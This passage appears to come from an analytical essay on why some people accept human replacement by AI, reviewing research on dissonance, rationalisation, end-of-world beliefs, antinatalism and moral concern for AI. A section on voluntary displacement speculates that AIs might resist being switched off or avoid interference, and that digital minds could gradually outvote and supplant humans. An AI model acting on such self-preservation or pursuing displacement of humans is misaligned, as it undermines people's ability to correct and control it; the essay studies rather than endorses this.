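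Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, criticised the replication because students who received plain instructions still felt moderately free. Those students may also have experienced dissonance, which would hide the effect of choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that the instructed group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, whose researchers still interpreted their results as support for the theory. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the replication data by how free each student felt instead of by group. Students who felt freer changed their minds more after arguing against their own view. This fits the theory, but students with very strong opinions might have felt less free because they resented the task, and might also have refused to change their minds.

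Sleegers and colleagues agree that they haven't disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment. But they collected about a hundred earlier studies of that kind and found an average of 17 people per group, when detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans in advance, which would have made it harder to keep analysing the data until they got a positive result. A large number of positive results from such small studies may mainly show that the negative ones went unpublished.

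A different kind of experiment has produced stronger evidence. People rate several objects, choose between two they like about equally, and then rate them all again. They usually like the chosen object more than before and the rejected one less. For fifty years psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like, until two critics noticed that the ratings could shift even if preferences stayed the same. Someone who slightly prefers one of two posters may happen to rate them equally at first, choose the one he prefers, and rate it more accurately the second time. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies designed to rule this out, with 2,191 participants. They still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no evidence that unpublished failures explained it.

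Those experiments resemble an engineer's situation more closely than the essay-writing ones do, because he chose his job over others he might have had. He may well like the job slightly more for having chosen it. But welcoming the end of the species would be a much larger change in attitude, and no experiment has come close to showing a change of that size.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also gives dissonance theory little support. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* (2025) reviews research on people who made real sacrifices. Military conscripts did not come to justify their service as the theory would suggest, students who went through harsh initiations did not feel more solidarity with their fraternities, and cults tended not to survive the failure of their prophecies. The cults are a better comparison for AI developers than the conscripts, who could blame the state for forcing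 them to serve. Festinger's most famous case concerned believers who supposedly grew more fervent after the world failed to end. If most such groups break up instead, people often respond to an uncomfortable contradiction by giving up the belief that caused it.

An AI developer could do the same and conclude that he was wrong to work on the technology, and some do leave. Kulveit's first step, that building something you fear is uncomfortable, is believable and fits what the students reported. The evidence for his second step, that the discomfort itself pushes people towards a flattering belief, is much weaker.

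### Coming to like what seems likely

Dissonance researchers have mostly studied people who were responsible for what they later justified. Most people who hear about superintelligence aren't responsible for it, so if they rationalise it, they must do so for another reason.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, proposed that people adjust their preferences to prepare for what they expect to happen. They find good things about an unwelcome event as it becomes more likely, and decide that a welcome one wasn't so desirable after all as it becomes less likely.

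People tend to like what they expect. Before the American presidential election of 1980, for example, the correlation between expecting Ronald Reagan or Jimmy Carter to win and preferring that candidate was 0.51. But wishful thinking would produce the same correlation, because people who like a candidate may overestimate his chances. To find out whether expectations change preferences, researchers have to change people's expectations.

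Just before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay and colleagues gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and people without a party a survey that made a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore seem more or less likely, and asked how desirable each result would be. Partisans found a candidate more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if they opposed him. In a second study, 203 students rated a large or small change in tuition fees after learning that its likelihood was low, medium or high. Again, people thought better of more likely outcomes, even unfavourable ones, but only when the outcome mattered to them.

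The effect therefore differs from following the crowd. People can follow a crowd without having a stake in the result, so if that were the cause, voters without a party should be the easiest to sway. Kay and colleagues expected the opposite, because people who don't care who wins have no disappointment to prepare for.

If people treat AI similarly, a forecast could change their values. Someone who reads that superintelligence will probably replace humanity might start to see replacement as less terrible, even if the forecaster said nothing in its favour. Those who cared most about the question would be the most likely to do this.

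When an expected change takes effect, people may rationalise it even more. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Kristin Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies of this, one of them preregistered. San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more once it was in force, and Ontarians did the same with a smoking ban. Both groups already knew about the bans, so learning of them can't explain the difference.

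This last finding applies much better to a gradual loss of control than to extinction, which would leave nobody to get used to it. If an AI takes over running hospitals and then courts, people who objected to each step might come to approve of it soon after it happened and be a little more willing to accept the next. Nobody has yet tracked people's opinions through such a change to see whether this happens.

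### When people resist instead

When people are forbidden to do something, they may make the best of it, or they may want to do it more than ever, a response that psychologists call reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) hypothesised that people rationalise a restriction if it is certain and resist it if there is any chance of escape.

In one experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it was probable liked them less. These differences came from frequent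 drivers, and neither version had a detectable effect on people who seldom drove.

Another possible explanation was that students who read that a law was certain may have inferred that nobody objected to it, and so that it was sensible. In the second experiment, the researchers told 258 Americans about a plan to ban phone use while driving in either the United States or India. The information about how officials would vote was the same for both countries, so people should have been equally likely to infer that the ban was sensible. Only the American ban changed people's attitudes. They said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them when the ban was certain, and more when it was uncertain. A ban with a small chance of failing provoked about as much resistance as one with a reasonable chance of failing.

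This last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier work by Kay and colleagues, who found that people warmed to outcomes that were merely likely. Many people see a takeover by AI as probable but avoidable. Kay's findings suggest that they would grow more accepting of such an outcome, while this result suggests that they would grow more hostile to it. The findings may differ because a ban takes away something people already do, on somebody's orders, whereas a voter whose candidate loses has no particular freedom to defend. Replacement by AI seems closer to the ban, since it would take away many freedoms.

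The experiments were also small. The first speed-limit study had about 25 people in each group and the phone study had about 32, well short of the 86 that Sleegers and colleagues recommend for a typical effect. Two of the main comparisons in the speed-limit study were just on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04 and p = 0.06). Until somebody repeats these studies with larger samples, they deserve some of the suspicion now directed at the dissonance experiments.

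Laurin and colleagues also suspect that people would not rationalise a change that was too sudden or abhorrent, however certain it was, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. This limit matters here because killing everyone is presumably worse than that. They add that how certain a change feels may matter more than how certain it is, so two people with the same information about AI could react in opposite ways.

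Nearly everyone in the first survey by Coleman and colleagues thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, so most people don't seem to feel that it is certain. If Laurin and colleagues are right, most of the public should be inclined to resist, and acceptance should be most common among people who no longer believe anything can be done. Some of them work in AI, where they hear every day how fast their competitors are moving.

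Laurin and colleagues speculate that the process can reverse. Citizens who think a dictatorship is permanent may make excuses for it until a similar regime falls in a neighbouring country, and then realise how much they hate their own. Similarly, some people who favour AI because it seems inevitable might come to oppose it if there were even one enforceable agreement to slow its development that looked likely to hold.

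### Expecting the end of the world

In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet, Cindel White and colleagues tested whether people who think the world is about to end stop trying to save it. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they ran a preregistered survey of 1,409 American adults in mid-2025. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

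Nearly a third of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction by this, some mean the destruction of the planet, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. These different meanings probably explain why the figure is so high when the median American in Coleman and colleagues' study put the chance of extinction this century at only 5%.

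The researchers measured beliefs about the end of the world on five dimensions: how close it is, how much humans will cause it, how much God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad (emotional valence). Each participant then read about one kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal, or technological, which included AI) and said how severe it was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

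| Belief about the end | Associated response to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is close | Sees risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Sees risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| A supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | Tolerates more risk; more support for extreme action |
| It will be good | Tolerates more risk; more support for extreme action |

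In Billet's survey, people who expected humans to bring about the end of the world soon supported drastic action more than others did, so they were not resigned to it. This fits poorly with his suggestion, in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change.

Belief that God or some other supernatural force would bring about the end was associated with less support for prevention. Someone who believes this presumably sees little point in martial law. Believing that the laws of physics or the logic of competition make superintelligence inevitable might discourage action similarly. But the survey didn't cover that belief, and its nonreligious participants scored very low on belief in supernatural causes, so we can't tell from it whether a secular belief in destiny has the same effect.

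The result for emotional valence is the oddest. People who think the end of the world will be a good thing were more willing than others to support extreme measures against global risks, even though they have an obvious reason to let the world end. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers find this puzzling. They checked religious fundamentalism and a taste for conspiracy theories, but neither explained it.

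The list of measures may be part of the answer, because someone who longs for the present order to collapse and a better one to follow might support overthrowing the government for its own sake, regardless of its effect on the risk in question. Another possibility is that people who expect a utopia want it to come about in the right way, not through a pandemic or a financial crash. Similarly, a successionist might look forward to conscious, happy machines replacing humanity and still want drastic action to stop a nuclear war, because it would kill the people who were going to build them.

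StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. Those shares are fairly large for a survey of attitudes. They don't show that the beliefs cause the attitudes, because someone already frightened by pandemics and nuclear weapons may conclude that the end is near.

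Billet also thinks such beliefs help people cope. He told DW that people who feel they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. An AI developer with a successionist outlook fits this description well, since he has a major role in the change and expects it to end very well. This is also close to what Kulveit says a relieving story must provide. Billet found that people with these beliefs are calmer about risk, but this could equally be because the beliefs calm them or because calm people find the beliefs attractive.

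### Statements of inevitability from AI developers

People in AI often say that nobody can stop it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Kulveit quotes them as an example of making human obsolescence look inevitable. The AI developer Teslo interviewed was also resigned to superintelligence, and Teslo has said that others in the industry want somebody to stop them.

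Such remarks don't clearly show rationalisation. A person who has rationalised an outcome should have come to like it, and Teslo's acquaintance would have preferred a different one. He did think it better than everyone dying. He may have been starting to talk himself into liking it, or he may just have been right. The people who want someone to stop them haven't accepted the outcome, and they sound more like the drivers who still had a chance of keeping the old speed limit.

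The founders of Mechanize may have concluded that automation was unstoppable and then learned to like it, or they may have wanted it all along and found it easy to believe that it was coming. They also had a business to run, and "someone will do this anyway" is a useful thing for a founder to tell employees with doubts, whether or not he shares them. We can't tell which explanation is right from that argument alone, because they would naturally have made it in all three cases.

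We also can't tell from such quotations how common the feeling is, because an engineer who thinks a treaty could work, and would welcome one, gives journalists much less to quote. A short quotation seldom makes clear whether the speaker means that he can't delay superintelligence by himself or that nobody can.

To find out whether a sense of inevitability changes what developers accept, researchers would have to vary it. They could give half of a group of AI employees an accurate account of how hard it would be to enforce a treaty, and the other half an equally accurate account of dangerous technologies that governments have restrained. They could then ask everyone how good or bad it would be for AI to replace humanity. If the first half judged it less bad, without reading any arguments for it, that would be the first direct evidence that developers persuade themselves to accept an outcome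 because they think it is coming.

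## Distrust of humans and attachment to AI successors

People can come to accept human extinction or replacement by AI without having any discomfort to relieve. They may think poorly of humanity, or highly of the AIs that might follow it, and they can hold either opinion without the other.

Suppose a retired prison officer has seen so much cruelty that he thinks the world would be better without people. If he expects machines built by people to be just as cruel, he might welcome human extinction but dread replacement by AI. A roboticist might love her students, her city and Bach's music, and still think that AIs will one day deserve the world more than we do. She would be horrified if humans died out and left no successors.

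Distrust of humans can also lead to a much milder position. A woman who thinks all politicians are corrupt may want to hand government over to an honest AI because she cares how people live.

### Dark personality traits and antinatalism

In *What's up with anti-natalists?*, Schönegger (2021) looked for a link between antinatalism and the "dark triad", three traits that psychologists associate with callousness. Psychopathy combines low empathy with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people, and narcissism is excessive self-admiration.

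In February 2020 he surveyed 276 Americans online and excluded 82 who could not summarise an argument they had just read. The other 194 rated four antinatalist statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Statement | Average agreement | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Having children is wrong because humans do so much harm | 2.93 | 0.49 |
| Benatar's asymmetry, in brief | 2.52 | 0.59 |
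| Benatar's asymmetry, at more length | 2.52 | 0.59 |
| Parents who expect their child to be miserable should not have it | 3.20 | 0.31 |

Total agreement with the four statements correlated with psychopathy (0.62), depression (0.54), Machiavellianism (0.49) and narcissism (0.29). When 99 of the same people answered again two months later, agreement still correlated with psychopathy (0.50) and Machiavellianism (0.47), but no longer with narcissism.

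These correlations are large for personality research, but they don't mean that the people who agreed were psychopaths. The questionnaire measures tendencies in the general public, and the average psychopathy score was 22 on a scale from 9 to 45. The average depression score was also well below the level that usually indicates depression.

Careless answers may have inflated the correlations. When Schönegger put the 82 excluded people back, the correlation with psychopathy rose to 0.67 and the one with narcissism from 0.29 to 0.47. He reasonably reports this to show that the exclusions did not create his result. But all four statements favour antinatalism, and most of the personality items are worded so that agreement raises the score. Someone who clicked "agree" throughout would therefore score high on antinatalism, psychopathy and narcissism. The people in the second survey had passed the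 comprehension check twice, and the correlations among them were lower. But there were only 99 of them, so the figure of 0.50 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.63.

Psychopathy correlated more strongly with both versions of Benatar's asymmetry, which don't criticise anyone, than with the statement about the harm humans do. We might expect the reverse if contempt for humanity explained the link. Perhaps people with little empathy are not much troubled by harm to animals and strangers. Agreement with the statement about harm fell from 2.93 in the first survey to 2.44 in the second, which took place during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. People may have thought better of one another in a crisis, or those who had suffered most may have had no time for a survey.

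Schönegger suggests that depression is part of the explanation, because someone who finds their own life hardly worth living may conclude that other people's lives are no better. Depression statistically accounted for some of the link between antinatalism and both psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But he measured everything at the same time, so he cannot rule out that thinking about antinatalism makes people depressed.

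In *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022) set out to replicate and extend his work. They considered whether people's most general beliefs about the world connect dark personality traits to anti-natalism. Someone who sees the world as dangerous and unjust, for example, might treat others ruthlessly and also be reluctant to bring a child into it.

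A less sinister possibility is that some people are more willing than others to follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. In Schönegger's survey, people who agreed with the antinatalist statements were also more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good in hypothetical dilemmas (r = 0.40).

### What a correlation with a trait can show

If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that a third of the people with above-average sympathy for antinatalism will have below-average psychopathy scores. People with above-average sympathy aren't necessarily antinatalists either. The average total in the first survey was 11.2, so a person who was neutral about all four statements, and therefore scored 12, would be above average.

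Schönegger did not recruit committed antinatalists, who may be quite different from members of the public who mildly agree with an antinatalist statement. In PsyPost's *Dark triad personality traits are more common among those who believe procreation*, he warned that he had studied only lay people and that nobody had yet validated his scale. Benatar wants to spare people suffering, so his most convinced followers could well be unusually compassionate, a possibility Schönegger mentions but did not test. Someone who can't bear the thought of a child in pain and someone who thinks life is worthless might both reject having children, and they would give the same answer on the questionnaire.

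Antinatalism could be true even if every antinatalist were callous, because people's personalities don't determine whether their views are true. For example, Zacher (2023) surveyed 839 employed people in Germany and found that environmental activism was associated with higher Machiavellianism and narcissism, but this isn't evidence that the climate is in good shape.

Personality is more relevant when a view depends on the believer's own experience. Someone who feels little pleasure is a poor judge of how much pleasure lives contain, and Benatar's claim that even the best lives are very bad depends partly on that judgement. Schönegger tentatively thinks that depressed people, and people who score high on the dark traits, are worse placed to assess antinatalism. He also considers the theory that mildly depressed people see things more accurately because they lack the usual optimism, but much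 of the evidence for it comes from tasks such as judging whether a button controls a light, which is different from judging whether life is worth living. Benatar's asymmetry argument doesn't depend on how pleasant anyone finds life, so critics still have to answer it.

### The need for chaos

Some people would like to see the present order destroyed. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) call this wish the need for chaos. They propose that it arises when people who crave status, and are willing to dominate others to get it, feel that they have lost it. Someone who sees no way to rise within the existing order may prefer to destroy it. The researchers regard the need for chaos as a state of mind that depends partly on circumstances, and found it was most strongly linked to a sense of having personally lost status.

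Eight surveys in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 people in total, measured the "need for chaos". The scale has seven statements, including one that society should be burned to the ground. The average score in the first survey was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. People with higher scores were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians of both parties, including their own. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the need for chaos scored about ten percentage points higher on the scale of willingness to share.

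One of the seven statements describes fantasising about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again, which comes close to human extinction. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues asked 12,250 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate all seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then sorted the respondents into four groups by their patterns of answers.

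| Group | Share, by country | Fantasises about the disaster | Feels like destroying beautiful things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | 60–70% | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Rebuilders | 8–13% | 3.48 | 1.29 |
| Medium chaos | 15–21% | 3.70 | 4.14 |
| High chaos | 3–10% | 6.09 | 6.57 |

The rebuilders wanted to tear down institutions and start over, but on average they slightly disagreed with the statement about the disaster. Only the high-chaos group clearly agreed with it, but that group agreed strongly with nearly every statement, including one about getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. Some of them may have been joking, like some of the people who tell a survey that extinction would be good. Arceneaux and colleagues had a similar worry about the medium-chaos group, whose American and British members tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

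Even someone who sincerely wants chaos has a reason to oppose extinction. If he wants higher status in the new order, he needs other people to outrank, and the fantasy leaves a small group alive. Replacement by AI would leave no human society for him to rise in. The need for chaos might still make someone reckless about technologies that could kill everyone, even if he doesn't accept extinction.

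The need for chaos is only weakly related to disliking people, so someone can have a strong need for chaos and still think well of others. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) reports a survey of 817 German speakers, in which the need for chaos had a correlation of 0.29 with misanthropy and −0.12 with faith in humanity. Misanthropy therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the need for chaos, and faith in humanity for between 1% and 2%. The need for chaos had a stronger correlation, 0.48, with thinking that political violence can be justified.

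### Moral concern for AI

People who care about AI often start from a principle they already apply to animals. A dog's pain matters because the dog feels it, regardless of its species. If a machine could feel pain, its pain would matter too, regardless of what the machine was made of. The moral circle, which has widened to include foreigners and then animals, might widen again in this way to include AI.

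This principle doesn't require excluding anyone from the moral circle, just as a couple who adopt a child don't have to give up the children they already have. To justify replacing humans with AIs, someone must also claim that the AIs' interests outweigh ours and that there isn't enough room for both.

*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) surveyed 283 American adults to find out who is willing to give AI moral consideration. The participants were younger and more liberal than the population as a whole. One measure was whether they thought considerations such as fairness apply to artificial beings. The standardised coefficients in the table are the number of standard deviations by which a person's tendency to exclude AI changes when the belief or feeling on the left rises by one standard deviation.

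| Belief or feeling | Change in excluding AI |
|---|---|
| Artificial beings count for less because of what they are made of | +0.48 |
| Humanity, nature and technology have no clear boundaries | −0.38 |
| Identifies as a science-fiction fan | −0.36 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | −0.29 |
| Robots threaten jobs or safety | +0.06 |

The first result is less informative than it looks, because one item in that measure states that artificial beings always matter less morally than humans. Anyone who agrees with that has almost answered the question about fairness. The link with science fiction is more interesting, since a person can enjoy novels about robots without holding any view about their rights. Such stories may make people more sympathetic to machines, or may appeal more to people who already are.

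Pauketat and Anthis asked people how much moral concern they had for 12 beings, including a refugee, a murderer, a chicken and an apple tree. People who cared about more of them were only slightly less likely to exclude AI from moral concern (r = −0.26), even though the list included robots and AI. Concern for AI seems to depend more on how people feel about machines than on how much they care about other beings.

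People who thought robots threatened jobs or safety were not detectably more likely to exclude AI, so it seems possible to fear machines and still think we should treat them fairly. But participants generally did not think AIs deserved the same concern as humans. When asked whether AIs' feelings are worth as much as human ones, they gave average ratings of 1.92 for current AIs and 3.15 for future AIs on a scale from 1 to 7.

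AI researchers are not much more certain than the public that machines will ever feel anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, along with a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults, in May 2024. The table gives median answers. AI has improved so much since then that opinions may have shifted.

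| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some AI had experiences in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that no AI ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Confidence needed before giving an AI some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

The last row is awkward for successionists who argue that a tiny chance of experience is enough because there would be so many AIs. The typical respondent wanted to be about two-thirds sure before giving an AI any moral consideration, which is a much smaller concession than letting AIs replace humans.

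Most people also thought that an AI with experiences should have responsibilities, such as behaving honestly, and they leaned towards giving it some protections. They were least willing to grant it autonomy, political rights such as voting, or a right to energy and updates. Support for protecting its welfare was much lower than support for protecting animals, and closer to support for protecting businesses. The public was more willing than the researchers to grant AIs energy and updates (49% against 35%), but also much more likely to say that developers should never build such systems (41% against 17%). Some people may oppose building them because they would rather not create a being to which they would have so many obligations.

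### How people might give way voluntarily

Moral concern for AI could eventually lead to AI displacing humans, even if nobody wanted this. Companies might first create digital minds that want to be free, because customers may find them more convincing. A lonely customer may not be convinced by a friend who is content to be owned, and a widower may feel that a copy of his wife isn't like her if it doesn't mind being switched off. Such desires could also appear by accident, because an AI pursuing a long project has a reason to avoid interference.

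If people believed that these minds were conscious, some would see owning them as slavery. Parliaments or courts might then let them keep their wages, own property and eventually vote. Software is easy to copy, so their numbers could grow quickly. If a thousand digital citizens doubled in number every month, they would outnumber 100 million human voters in 17 months.

A majority of digital minds would have to decide how much to spend on humans. If a small group of people each needed a trillion dollars a year to live decently, most of us would want to help them, but perhaps not at that price, and we might hope that the group would gently dwindle. Digital minds with exactly our values could think the same about humans if the resources that one of us needs for food and land could support thousands of them. Humanity might then disappear after a series of decisions that each seemed kind or fair,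 even if engineers had given the AIs perfectly good values.

There are several ways this might not happen. Copying could keep digital workers poor, because a mind that asked for higher wages would have to compete with many duplicates. Resources might be so plentiful that supporting humans would take only a tiny share of them. Digital minds might also look after us as people look after their grandparents, or respect our property as most people respect the property of weaker people. Humans and digital minds could also live under separate governments, with neither voting in the other's elections.

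The first obstacle is public opinion, because respondents to a survey by Dreksler and colleagues were least willing to grant AI things like votes and autonomy. But the respondents were answering questions about hypothetical machines. Someone who has talked to the same AI companion every evening for ten years might answer differently if it asked for its freedom.

He would not be a successionist. He might want humanity to last forever and still think he had no right to own her, so his attachment to one AI could help bring about a replacement he would oppose.

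### Living on through AI

The AI researcher at Faggella's symposium who told Vox that he was okay with extinction "on the cosmic level" was attached to the human spirit, which he thought would live on in AIs. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "symbolic immortality" for the sense that we outlast our deaths through our children, our work, our faith or the natural world. Someone who feels this may find death easier to accept. The researcher seems to apply the same thought to the whole species, with AI as the work that survives.

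His remark makes sense only if he thinks well of humanity. The prison officer would be dismayed to learn that machines had absorbed the human spirit, because he hoped to be rid of it. A successionist who says that humans are vicious, but that AIs deserve to succeed us because they carry on our culture, should explain why they would carry on only the good parts.

It is also unclear what part of humanity would survive in AIs. A sealed library on the Moon would preserve human writing more exactly than any AI, yet few people would say that extinction was fine as long as the library was safe. The researcher presumably values AIs because they could use what they learned to write new poems or finish old proofs. But they would preserve some people much better than others. A model could learn from the millions of words a novelist wrote, but would have hardly any trace of the jokes or singing of a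 grandmother who wrote nothing down.

Psychologists have tried to test whether the fear of death makes people cling to things that will outlast them. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s, people manage this fear by holding on to a culture that gives them lasting significance. In a typical experiment, some Americans write about their own death and others write about something else. Both groups then judge two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. The theory predicts that thinking about death will increase the preference for the writer who praises the country.

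The evidence looked excellent for many years, but a large replication has since failed. Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments in 2010 and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and effects of this kind. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated one of the classic experiments in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, and could not reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that had followed advice from the original researchers. Pyszczynski and two colleagues had disputed the analysis in an earlier draft of the paper, arguing that the effect did appear in some of those laboratories. One failed replication can't refute a whole theory, but it makes the 2010 average hard to trust.

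Even if the effect were real, it would explain little about successionism. Most people's culture is a human one, so a reminder of death should make them more protective of humanity. Only someone who already saw AI as the continuation of his own work should become more attached to AI. The researcher at the symposium may hold his view because he thinks culture is what matters about humans and doesn't need human bodies, rather than to manage a fear of death.

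### Parallels with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the hopes of writers such as Moravec with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. He finds in both a dissatisfaction with the present world and the weakness of the body, and an expectation of a new world whose inhabitants have better bodies. Some accelerationists make the comparison themselves. Vox reports that Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, calls the movement a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. A biologist at the symposium expected only a select group of people to make it through a merger with AI, which is somewhat like the religious belief that only the elect will be saved.

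A prediction can resemble a religious belief and still be true, and the resemblance can hide an important difference. Christians who look forward to a new world usually hope to be in it, and people who want to upload their minds to computers have a similar hope. The researcher at the symposium, however, thought it would be okay if no humans survived. His attitude is closer to that of someone who works for the future without minding whether anyone he knows will benefit.

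### Measuring the two motives together

None of the surveys above measured all three attitudes in the same people: a low opinion of humanity, a high opinion of AI and acceptance of replacement. Schönegger did not ask about AI. Pauketat and Anthis did not ask whether humans should be replaced by it, and Dreksler and colleagues asked instead about rights and bans.

Joining separate findings can't fill the gap, because two correlations don't determine a third. If misanthropy had a correlation of 0.5 with thinking human extinction would be good, and that view had a correlation of 0.5 with wanting AI to take our place, the correlation between misanthropy and wanting AI to take our place could still be anything from −0.5 to 1. Misanthropes might be the strongest supporters of replacement, or they might tend to oppose it because, like the prison officer, they expect machines to resemble the people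 who built them.

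## The claim that technology makes people nihilistic

Modern technology could cause both a low opinion of humanity and a high opinion of machines. Several philosophers think it makes people's lives emptier, or makes them ashamed of being human, and someone in that state might not much mind if humanity ended. Most of these philosophers were writing about daily life with machines, so applying their ideas to extinction requires a further inference.

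### Nietzsche, Heidegger and Anders

In the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), written before television existed, Friedrich Nietzsche describes how people numb themselves when life feels empty. He pictures whole populations sinking into depression without knowing why. He suspects bodily causes, including disease and bad diet, but the sufferers look for somebody to blame. The "ascetic priest", his name for a religious leader who preaches self-denial, tells them to blame themselves.

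The priest then offers relief, though none of his methods treats the cause of the suffering. He teaches people to want and feel as little as possible, much like an animal in hibernation. He keeps them busy with routine work, which leaves little room in the mind for sorrow. He encourages small kindnesses, which let the giver feel slightly superior, and gathers the unhappy into communities where they can forget themselves. Nietzsche considered these methods innocent compared with the last one, which is to stir up emotions such as guilt so violently that people stop noticing the duller pain.

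In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Martin Heidegger uses "enframing" for a way of seeing in which everything real appears as "standing-reserve", a stock of resources waiting to be used. A hillside, for example, appears as so many tonnes of ore. He insists that enframing itself is "nothing technological, nothing on the order of a machine", so someone who owned no machines could still see a forest only as timber.

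People can be seen as stock too. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of holidays, which we take to "recharge our batteries" so that we can be more productive when we return. Heidegger worries that this way of seeing drives out all others, until nobody notices that there are any. Humans then think of themselves as lords of the earth with technology as their tool. Heidegger (1977), in *The Turning*, says the truth is closer to the reverse, because humans are under orders to help technology along. O'Brien, in *Commentary on Heidegger’s “The Question Concerning Technology”*, warns against reading this as just another complaint about the modern world.

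If humans are stock, replacing them with something more efficient may be no more troubling than replacing an old turbine. Heidegger does not draw that conclusion in these passages, but one of Shiller's reasons for replacing humanity is that artificial creatures would use resources more efficiently. But Shiller also cares how good those creatures' lives would be, a concern that does not apply to turbines.

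Günther Anders, a former student of Heidegger's, described the shame that people can feel in front of machines. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he recalls visiting a technical exhibition with a friend who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back when an elaborate machine began to work. Anders concluded that the friend was ashamed of having such clumsy hands in front of such precise equipment. He called this "Promethean shame", after the Titan who stole fire for humanity. Engineers design every part of a machine for its purpose, whereas a person is simply born, and someone who compares the two may wish he had been made instead of born.

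Mint's *AI versus German philosophers* (2026) explains that the German writer Rüdiger Safranski similarly adds AI to Freud's list of blows to human vanity, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud's own account of the unconscious. He finds this blow especially humiliating because we built the machines ourselves. But Safranski is an optimist who thinks that the earlier blows arguably raised humanity up, and that AI has merely exposed our mistake in thinking that intelligence made us special.

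Promethean shame is different from nihilism. People are ashamed of clumsy hands only if they value skill, so the shame leads more naturally to the idea that machines deserve our place than to the idea that nothing matters, though it needn't lead to either. Anders himself spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons because they could end humanity.

### Gertz's five tactics

Nolen Gertz, a philosopher at the University of Twente, applies Nietzsche's ideas to the internet. In *Nihilism and Technology*, Gertz (2018) argues that our nihilism and our technologies have become intertwined. Gertz accepts Heidegger's diagnosis but, according to Poulos in *Netflix and Nil*, rejects Heidegger's remedy of recovering meaning by thinking, because it leaves people too passive.

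In Gertz's account, the technology industry plays the role of the ascetic priest. Sullins writes in *Nihilism and Technology*, a review of Gertz's book, that on this account technologists make us loathe our weaknesses and then promise that apps and devices will let us overcome them. Gertz finds a modern version of each of the priest's five methods.

| Nietzsche's tactic | Gertz's modern version | Examples |
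|---|---|---|
| Self-hypnosis | Techno-hypnosis | Television, Netflix, YouTube |
| Mechanical activity | Data-driven activity | Fitbit, Apple Watch, Amazon warehouse work |
| Petty pleasures | Pleasure economics | Kickstarter, Airbnb, Tinder |
| Herd instinct | Herd networking | Facebook |
| Orgies of feeling | Orgies of clicking | Angry comments, likes and reposts |

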